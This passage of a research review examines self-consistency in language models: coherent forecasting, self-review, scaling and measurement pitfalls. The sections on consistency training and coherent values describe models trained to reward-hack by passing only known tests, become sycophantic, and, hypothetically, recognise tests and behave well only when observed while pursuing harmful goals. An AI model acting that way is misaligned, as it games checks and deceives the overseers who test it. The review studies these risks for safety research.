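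Projection also depends on having the right logical relations, and can make forecasts less accurate if they are wrong. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) found clear gains in accuracy for negations, conjunctions and sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, but only a borderline gain for claims joined by "or". Kotawala attributes the weaker result to a few "or" questions whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed relation.

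The same paper examines systems that divide a question among several models. In one case, four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest IPO by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. Exactly one sector had to be right, but the chances added up to 250%. Kotawala proved that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical relation connects the claims of different parts. Projecting all four forecasts together removes the incoherence, but someone must first tell the system that the sectors are mutually exclusive. Three other fixes relied on language models instead, including telling them about this structure and having another model combine the answers. Each fix either failed or made things worse.

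Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that takes a question, generates a related one such as its negation, and gets forecasts for both from GPT-4o-mini. It replaces these forecasts with the coherent pair that a trader in their logarithmic market would choose, then returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

This procedure doesn't guarantee consistency even on the relation it corrects. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of that rewording. The forecaster answers the original question by combining the first two probabilities, which gives about 55%. It answers the first rewording by combining the last two, which gives about 65%. Negation is less of a problem because negating a claim twice gives back the original claim, so the forecaster can combine the same two probabilities for both questions.

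Applying the procedure repeatedly, up to four times, made forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, with the largest gains for negation and the smallest for the expected-evidence check. It did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. When the questions come in pairs, each repetition doubles the number of forecasts, so four repetitions take 16 forecasts for one answer. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions because of the cost, so correcting many relations at once might work better.

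### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging removes random variation but not a systematic difference between two wordings. It helped only modestly in Andrews and Sarkar's test, because GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated the same forecast. It helped more in a test by Yuan and colleagues, whose forecaster, GPT-5.1, searched the web before answering. Averaging ten runs reduced violations by about half and made forecasts more accurate, but cost ten times as much.

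A model's confidence can also be measured by how often it repeats an answer. For any one question, the shares of the different answers always add up to 100%, but confidence on related questions can still be inconsistent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the last step alone, given the correct answer to the first. Getting the whole question right requires getting the last step right, so confidence on the whole question should never be higher, but it was for 31% of questions. They took only 16 samples per question, so chance probably accounts for some of these violations.

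### Asking related questions together

In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, putting all 14 questions about a stock's return in one prompt reduced incoherence the most. The incoherence that remained was roughly the amount rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events with a looser logical connection increased incoherence.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model given all the questions together can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers add up. Coherent answers within one prompt therefore don't show that the model's answers would be coherent across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues compare the two settings and also treat coherence within one chat as the weaker property.

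Correcting forecasts with arithmetic alone can also make them less accurate. Yuan and colleagues compared ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, and GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. In the table, negative numbers are improvements. The middle column covers forecasts that should add up to 100%, and the last column covers events where one implies another.

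| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model that revises the group together | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts in every group coherent but less accurate. The trained model, a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads all the forecasts in a group along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. Its training gave about equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning can show which of two conflicting forecasts has better support, and projection cannot take this into account. However,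 the trained model does not guarantee consistency. It also requires GPT-5.1 to forecast every related question as well as the original.

A developer who knows in advance which events matter can guarantee consistency more easily. In the stock test, the developer could ask the model only for the probabilities of the four basic ranges, rescale them to add up to 100%, store them, and calculate every other probability by addition. All 14 answers would then be coherent, even for users in separate conversations. A question about a second stock or another day would need a new and larger set of stored probabilities.

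## Are more consistent models more accurate or better behaved?

More consistent models are usually more accurate, but general ability may explain part of this link, and its strength varies greatly between tests. Inconsistency is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, although it cannot reveal mistakes that a model makes every time. Consistency training has mixed effects on behaviour. In models deliberately trained to have faults, it tended to weaken some faults and strengthen others.

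### Correlations with accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar compared their 15 models' arbitrage profits with their Brier scores on the same stock forecasts. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so many ranks depend on tiny differences in accuracy. The difference in profit was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the difference in Brier score was clear for 32. Some models' training data also extends past the forecast dates, and a model that had memorised the outcomes would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent.

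Part of the correlation arises because incoherence itself worsens the Brier score. By the geometry behind Predd and colleagues' theorem, it raises the total score by at least the squared distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set. An arbitrage profit of 0.2, like Mistral Small 3.2's, means that at least one forecast is off by 0.2, which adds at least 0.04 to the total. Over 14 forecasts, that is about 0.003 each, or 15% of the gap between the best and worst models. For GPT-OSS-120B, whose profit was 0.002, the minimum is negligible.

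Paleka and colleagues found that the link between consistency and accuracy depends on which consistency check is used. The table shows the correlation between consistency violations, scored with their betting measure, and Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles |
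|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The measure based on statistical noise gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The forecasters used only eight different models, which may be why the negation result differed so much between the two question sets.

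Consistency on the two conditional checks correlated most strongly with forecasting accuracy. A forecaster who always answers 50% fails both checks, so they are harder to pass with uninformative answers. This doesn't fully explain the stronger correlations, because such a forecaster also fails the "but" check, whose correlation on the website questions was only 0.20.

Oesterheld is interested in consistency because philosophical questions have no agreed answers to check against. For example, nobody knows whether insects are conscious, so a developer cannot reward the right answer. But people can agree that two wordings of the question should get the same answer. He tested whether models that rate reworded critiques more consistently are also better at ranking critiques by quality.

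Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking error was 0.38. That figure excludes one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which is not statistically significant, but barely changes the rank correlation of 0.36. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent, so consistency is at best a rough guide to skill at this task.

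### General ability as a common cause

In a comment on Oesterheld's post, someone who had also studied rewordings objected that a more capable model may contradict itself less and make fewer errors without either improvement causing the other.

One way to test whether consistency and accuracy are related is to keep the model fixed and vary its prompt and temperature. Oesterheld did this with 116 random combinations for GPT-5 Nano and found a correlation of 0.24 between inconsistency and error, so differences in consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variance in error. The true link may be stronger, because both measurements were noisy. With 105 combinations for Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03.

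Paleka and colleagues instead compared consistency with general ability as predictors of forecasting accuracy. Their forecasters' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of forecasting questions. Both correlations are slightly lower than those for the ten consistency checks together. Consistency may therefore provide some extra information about forecasting skill, but the differences are small for so few forecasters.

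Even a strong correlation across models would not mean that making one model more consistent makes it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for consistency, accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained on their measures could learn to score well without forecasting better. One remedy they suggest is an adversary that chooses checks the model is likely to fail. Chandak and colleagues found that training on real outcomes improved both accuracy and coherence, which suggests that training for accuracy can also make a model more consistent.

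### Using inconsistency to find wrong answers

Consistency can also help show which of a model's answers to trust. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test this by adding an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before a question. In one question, Buckingham Palace had 295 visitors one day and 317 the next, and the model has to find the increase. The added sentence says that many tourists visited an ancient castle that weekend. The answer is still 22, so the added sentence should not affect a model that works it out reliably.

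The researchers take 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with various added sentences. The score is

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

where P and P′ are the distributions of answers without and with the added sentences, and D is a distance between 0 and 1. If D were the total variation distance, a model that always answered 22 to the plain question but only 80% of the time with an added sentence would score 0.8. Wu and colleagues mainly use another distance, maximum mean discrepancy, which can also compare longer texts.

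They compared this score with three other signs of confidence: agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across rewordings, and the model's stated confidence. For each measure, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over 16 models. This chance would be 0.5 for a measure that carried no information.

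| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Rewording | Stated confidence | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| Facts in long texts (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
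| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |

Added sentences did best on every benchmark, but repeated sampling was never far behind. On facts in long texts, repeated sampling did better on a separate measure of how well each method identifies wrong answers. Rewording did slightly worse than repeated sampling throughout, perhaps because some rewordings changed the meaning of the question. Added sentences had their biggest advantage on obscure facts, where the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.17, compared with 0.39 for repeated sampling.

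A weakness of the score is that it compares two distributions, so a model that guesses, choosing each of two answers half the time with or without the added sentence, has a distance of zero and a perfect score.

Consistency tests cannot detect a stable false belief. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may say so in every sample, however the question is reworded and whatever irrelevant sentence is added. Its answers are then as consistent as those of a model that has learned the correct capital equally well. Suppose a model gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers, and a test flags 5 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones as unstable. Discarding the flagged answers raises accuracy from 70% to 87%, but it leaves the ten wrong answers that the model repeats most reliably.

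Wu and colleagues found many questions that models answered consistently but often incorrectly, including a cluster in school statistics, the benchmark on which all four methods performed closest to chance. Catching such errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work or another model that does not make the same error.

### Models that check their own work

Many AI systems have a model review its own output, for example by checking code it wrote for bugs. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models apply the same concepts when they produce something as when they judge it. In each test, a model produces an output with a specified property, then evaluates that output in response to a new prompt. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model only with itself.

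In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a football stadium and listed its attributes, but later denied that the line had all of them.

The researchers ran 12 such tests on ten models, using 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. They corrected each agreement rate for chance, so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, for example, 75% agreement becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Scores varied widely. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on the "none of the above" test, but above 0.8 on several tests that asked for examples or attributes.

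For each model and concept, they then compared agreement with how often the model repeated a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes. Models with higher agreement repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. In their statistical model, raising agreement by 0.1 multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.12. For a model that repeated 40% of the mistakes, that increase would bring the rate to about 43%.

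A model that reviews its work using the same faulty understanding will approve its own mistakes, which may explain why models with higher agreement made more mistakes. If so, higher agreement on a concept should also predict more mistakes on it within a single model, but it did not. The link appeared only between models, so it rests on a comparison of just ten models, which differ in many other ways. Mancoridis and Hitzig also note that a model that tends to say yes can appear consistent, since agreement often means approving its own output.

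Leaving out one test also weakened the link substantially. In that test, a model produces a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. This resembles a common medical mistake in the data, in which a model gives broadly correct advice but doesn't warn when to seek urgent care. The result is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as independent confirmation, but it is weak evidence that consistency itself causes mistakes.

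### Consistency training on misaligned models

Africa and Mani tested the effect of consistency training on behaviour directly. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have a known fault, which produced 108 misaligned models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again. Bias-augmented training and activation training were two of the seven. The other five have the model generate its own training examples:

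- **Self-confidence:** the model writes three replies, and the method keeps the one to which it assigns the highest average log probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding:** the software generates replies in several ways, and a separate small model picks one.
- **Multi-view consistency:** the method keeps a reply only if it agrees with a reply in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- **Self-refinement:** the model writes a draft and then improves it.
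- **Self-rewarding:** the model scores its own reply, and training uses the reply together with the score.

They tested four faults. Models that learned reward hacking, for example, wrote programs that passed only the known tests. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice. Models with a spurious correlation judged restaurant reviews partly by irrelevant cues, such as whether a review mentioned the ambiance. Sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, although the users in their training examples were always right.

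The table shows how often the training reduced each fault, and the average change in percentage points for two of the methods.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Bias-augmented training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

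The increase in sycophancy seems to conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results, where the same two methods reduced it, but the starting models differed. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose replies to plain prompts were mostly not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so the replies used as training targets were often sycophantic too.

### When does selection amplify a fault?

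Some of these methods generate several replies and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved a condition under which this can make a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that a reply with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, neither choosing the highest-scoring of k replies nor increasing k can make the fault less common. If η never rises as s rises, neither can make it more common.

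Suppose half of a model's replies score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring replies and 20% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A single reply is then faulty 40% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three replies is chosen, at least one of the three has a high score in 7 cases out of 8, so the chosen reply is faulty 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 55% of the time. If both fault rates were 40%, choosing by score would have no effect on how often the reply is faulty.

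The rate of faults usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring replies, so selection should have had little effect. In a test on reward hacking, training without selection reduced the fault about as much as training with it, or more. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a change in the overall style and content of the training replies, rather than selection among them.

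A control experiment supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Training models on a single reply to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average reduction in emergent misalignment was under one point. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Choosing or revising replies therefore seems to contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

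Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Replies from two models of different sizes to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of one model's answers to related prompts. Another control, which selected replies with an external reward model, produced the same pattern of effects, so the effects may not be specific to consistency.

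The increase in sycophancy may not apply to released assistants. It averaged 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the experiment, but was close to zero in the versions already trained as assistants. The few runs on 70-billion-parameter models also gave different results, including more reward hacking. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A method can therefore reduce the fault developers are measuring and still make a model less safe in another way.

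### Would more coherent values make AI safer?

If a model's values are the same in every context, auditors can learn more from each test. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand. A random sample of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of revealing this. A model that misbehaved on every prompt would be easy to catch, but it would do more harm if nobody tested it.

Pres and colleagues discuss a more serious risk in an appendix. Strong pressure to be consistent across many contexts may encourage a model to form a single representation of what it is and how it tends to behave. The model could use this representation to recognise when developers are training or testing it. If it also had harmful goals, it could behave well during tests and pursue those goals at other times.

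They nevertheless expect consistent models to be easier to oversee. A model trained to describe its behaviour accurately might report a deceptive intention when asked, and they cite a case in which misaligned models reported their misalignment. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the model has to keep more of its answers and actions consistent.

This argument works only if the training checks a model's descriptions of itself against what it does in situations that matter. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and always describes itself as well behaved, would pass any consistency check that uses only tests it can recognise. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency alone does not guarantee honesty, and that plausible explanations easily persuade people. They therefore recommend separate tests for deception and for whether a model knows it is being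 tested.

Another objection is that coherence is a large part of what would make advanced AI dangerous, because a system with conflicting aims is less able to pursue any of them for long. On this view, researchers should study coherence training in experimental models but not use it in products. One reply is that AI systems may unify their values anyway as they become more capable. If so, it would be safer for this to happen gradually, while developers can still notice and correct problems.

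The disagreement is partly about whether developers can give a model good values before making those values consistent. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for new problems afterward. They did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault, the kind they say consistency training tends to strengthen.

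## What evidence would show a limit, or refute one?

Arguments about a limit to consistency often mix three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No training can guarantee consistency on every prompt | A proof that covers every training method | One method with a proof that it never produces a contradiction |
| Pointwise training leaves a gap that scale does not close | Contradictions that level off above zero as models grow | Contradictions that keep falling towards zero as models grow |
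| Current models are inconsistent | Contradictions that remain after researchers rule out measurement errors | Contradictions that disappear once researchers fix those errors |

A guarantee of consistency covers every prompt, so a single contradiction refutes it for that model, but another training method might still succeed. The claim that no method can succeed needs a condition about accuracy, because a system that looks up every answer in one stored scenario will always be consistent, even if its answers are wrong.

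Tests alone cannot guarantee that a model never contradicts itself. If a model contradicts itself on a share r of prompt pairs, the chance of finding no contradiction in n random pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r = 3/n. Finding no contradictions in 10,000 random pairs rules out rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion pairs would contain about 300,000 contradictions.

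A lasting gap is a claim about a trend, so one contradiction says almost nothing about it. Suppose the rate of contradictions in a model with N parameters follows

rate(N) = aN^(−b) + c

where a and b describe how the rate shrinks and c is what would remain in an infinitely large model. The claim is that c is above zero for pointwise training. The table shows how similar two such trends can look.

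| Parameters | No lasting gap (c = 0) | Lasting gap (c = 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 14% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 9.8% | 11% |
| 1 trillion | 6.9% | 9.5% |

The trends differ by only about one percentage point at 100 billion parameters, so a small measurement error could decide which one seems right.

### Testing the two main predictions

The two-author theorem predicts that the cross-format gap persists as training loss falls, and that a cross-input term can close it. Dragonevskiy's results loosely fit both predictions, because the gap did not shrink steadily with model size and training against the trader narrowed it.

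Neither result is a strong test. The Qwen models had already been trained further as assistants, so they were not simply approaching the likelihood optimum. Nobody knows how strongly style and opinion correlate in their training text, either. A cross-input term penalises the gap directly, so almost any theory would predict that it helps.

The runs with only the accuracy anchor are harder to explain with the theorem. Their targets were the same in both formats, so the large gap that remained on new claims suggests that the model generalised poorly, not that the targets favoured inconsistency.

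The size of the gap is a more telling test. For two equally prolific authors, the gap should equal the correlation between style and author. If models simply fail to connect two formats, the gap need not depend on that correlation.

Dragonevskiy also predicted, from the ladder of coherence standards, that a model trained to be coherent on groups of up to k claims would become coherent on new groups of that size, but not on larger ones. The trader bet only on pairs, so groups of three claims tested this. For claims joined by "and", the average profit was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after, which fits the prediction. But it rose to 0.118 in the control runs, so the trader seems to have prevented some damage even on groups of three.

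The transitivity results contradicted the prediction more clearly, since coherence improved in all ten runs of the later experiment. Dragonevskiy suggests that the improvement depends on the vocabulary rather than the logical pattern. If so, training on pairs of claims about which mountain is higher would also improve coherence on groups of three such claims.

This result counts against the prediction but not the theorem behind it. The theorem shows that coherence on small groups does not guarantee coherence on larger ones, which leaves open whether training on small groups can help. Transitivity is also an easy test, because a model that denies every comparison passes it. Longer patterns that the untrained model often fails would be more informative.

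### Do larger models contradict themselves less?

For six sizes of Qwen3, *Same Question, Different Answers* compares error rates on school arithmetic (GSM8K) with how often the original answer differs from the majority answer.

| Parameters | Wrong in original wording, GSM8K | Mismatch, GSM8K | Mismatch, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.3% | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.9% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
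| 4 billion | 9.2% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| 8 billion | 6.8% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| 14 billion | 5.4% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 32 billion | 5.8% | 4.1% | 13.7% |

Mismatches became much rarer as models grew to 14 billion parameters, and the rise at 32 billion is small enough to be chance. On GSM8K, the error rate fell by a factor of 6.4 from the smallest model to the largest, and the mismatch rate by a factor of 4.3. Larger models may therefore contradict themselves less often mainly because they make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they still make may depend on wording at least as much as smaller models' mistakes do. Six models from one family, spanning a factor of about 50 in size, cannot show whether the mismatch rate would level off above zero.

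### The share of error that varies

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a related question, which is whether a model's errors are the same each time it attempts a task. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers spread around that average. One measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of error due to variance, which is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time.

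Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average squared error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The variance's share of the error is therefore q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q, the same as the accuracy.

| Chance of a right answer | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share | Chance that two attempts disagree |
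|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% | 32% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% | 2% |

The last model is by far the most repeatable but has the highest variance share, so an increase in this share does not mean that a model disagrees with itself more often.

The measure also misses contradictions between answers to different prompts. If a model always gives Anna the right answer and always gives Ben the wrong one, all its error is bias, so the variance share is zero even though the two answers conflict every time.

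Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. For multiple-choice questions, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples, which varied the prompt slightly without changing the question. They mainly used a logarithmic version of the split for these questions, and squared error gave similar results. For coding, they applied squared error to whether each software test passed.

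To study the effect of model size, they gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, the variance share fell on the easiest questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

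They also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the error. The models always picked the most likely token, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated sampling.

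Longer reasoning had a clearer effect than model size. The variance share was higher on questions that made models reason longer. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison does not settle Hägele and colleagues' conclusion, because harder questions could explain both the longer reasoning and the variable answers. But they also compared attempts at the same question, and those with longer-than-usual reasoning had a higher variance share at similar accuracy.

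Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. If squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance to 0.005 and its share of the error from 80% to 11%. The experiment with o4-mini confirmed this pattern, so a high variance share is not in itself a lasting limit. However, averaging is often impractical when a system's actions cannot be undone.

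*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence, since a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also points out that Gemma 3's variance share fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of questions. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In a summary for the Anthropic website, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and this measure inconsistent. Their results show that greater accuracy need not make the remaining errors more repeatable, but they don't show whether contradictions across prompts level off.

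### Measurement errors that can mislead either side

Invalid rewordings can make models look inconsistent no matter how much they improve. If a rewording changes the question, a perfect model should change its answer, and this would be counted as a contradiction. If 2% of rewordings are invalid, about 10% of sets of five contain at least one. Measures based on the majority answer are less affected than rates that count any disagreement. Stricter checks of the rewordings did not change the conclusions of *Same Question, Different Answers*.

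Automatic rewording can also change a task in predictable ways. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write about 265,000 rewordings for six benchmarks. Accuracy fell across the 34 models they tested, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. However, they instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment, which could alter questions in HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose which of four endings best continues a passage. They checked the rewordings, but a fall in accuracy could still partly reflect altered questions.

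Sampling noise can also look like a lasting gap. If a model answers yes with 50% probability to each of two wordings, and researchers estimate each probability from 30 samples, the two estimates will differ by about 10 percentage points on average, although the true gap is zero. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem, as does the correction Oesterheld used for ratings.

Errors in how software reads a model's answers are harder to notice. Dragonevskiy's first run offered lettered options in Cyrillic, and one letter was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". The software therefore counted some answers as their opposites, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. In another case, a chat template for reasoning models filled the position where the software expected the answer. A third format, with numbered choices, gave answers that barely correlated with those from the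 other formats and flipped when the prompt began with an irrelevant remark.

Dragonevskiy excluded groups of claims in which the expected answer tokens received less than half of the probability, but this filter caught none of the three faults. Comparing formats exposed them, though that comparison can hide real inconsistency if researchers discard every format that disagrees with the others. A safer check is to include claims so simple that any capable model should judge them correctly. If a format appears to reverse those answers, the fault is probably in how the answers were read.

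Strict answer matching can make a model look far more sensitive to prompts than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the task. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, they first scored open models by the probability of each listed option. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether the full reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models, so their ranking depended much less on the template.

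A fixed rule can work as well as a model judge if it recognises equivalent answers. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that treated different forms of an expression as equal. The rank correlation was 0.96 with either the software or a model judge.

One study concludes that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation. Its evidence supports this for average accuracy and rankings, but less so for individual answers. For each of six benchmarks, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked with 12 prompt templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this happened for 48%. These gains and losses can cancel out in the average, as they do when questions are reworded.

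Overconfidence can make a model look more coherent than it is. Suppose a model gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1 and contradicts itself on 40% of pairs of a claim and its negation. The profit is 0.5 on those pairs and zero on the rest, so the median is zero and the mean is 0.2. To detect such confidence, Dragonevskiy used

informativeness = 1 − H(p)/H(0.5)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The score is 0 at 50%, about 0.53 at 90% and 1 at complete certainty. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 on almost every kind of claim, whereas the 1.5-billion model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Part of the apparent gain in coherence with size is therefore a gain in confidence. SmolLM3-3B did not follow this pattern, as it was much more confident about real things than invented ones.

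A model that always picks the same option will also be consistent, because no rewording can change its answer. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, four models had identical accuracy on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as they would if each always picked the same option.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train models from scratch at five sizes, such as 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 10 billion parameters. Each size would need several runs, because one of Dragonevskiy's four runs at 7 billion parameters collapsed. The training text would describe an invented world in which two authors disagree about many facts. Undisputed records elsewhere in the text would imply which author is right, so that a model could be both consistent and accurate.

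The correlation between style and author would be 0.4 for half of the subjects and zero for the other half. A model that only imitated the text should show a gap of about 40 points on the first half and none on the second. Any gap on the second half would be due to imperfect learning or faulty measurement.

The researchers would then fine-tune each model in two ways, using the same prompt pairs, correct answers and amount of computation. One method would score each answer separately, and the other would add a cross-input term, such as the one Pres and colleagues propose, to score the answers jointly. Because both methods use the same pairs, any difference in results would come from the joint scoring, not from wider coverage.

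Fine-tuning would include rewordings and negations for only some subjects. The tests would cover the other subjects and add contrapositives and chains of three to five claims, which neither version had trained on. The researchers would check the rewordings by hand, read probabilities directly, and report accuracy and informativeness with every gap.

| Test on new subjects | Prediction if pointwise training leaves a lasting gap | Prediction if scale closes the gap |
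|---|---|---|
| Pointwise training, style linked to opinion | The gap levels off above zero as models grow | The gap keeps falling towards zero |
| Pointwise training, style unrelated to opinion | The gap is much smaller than when style is linked to opinion | The gap falls towards zero |
| Added cross-input term | The gap closes at sizes where pointwise training leaves one | The term helps small models but adds little in the largest |

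The longer chains would test the ladder separately. If the ladder is right, contradictions on these chains will remain even when the cross-input term removes contradictions on pairs. If the contradictions on the chains also disappear and accuracy stays high, the transitivity result was not a special case.

The researchers should also vary the share of subjects the fine-tuning covers, for example 10%, 30% and 90%. If the gap levels off with size at 10% coverage but closes at 90%, the cause is missing data rather than pointwise scoring. If it levels off at the same value whatever the coverage, and closes only with the cross-input term, that would be strong evidence for a lasting gap.
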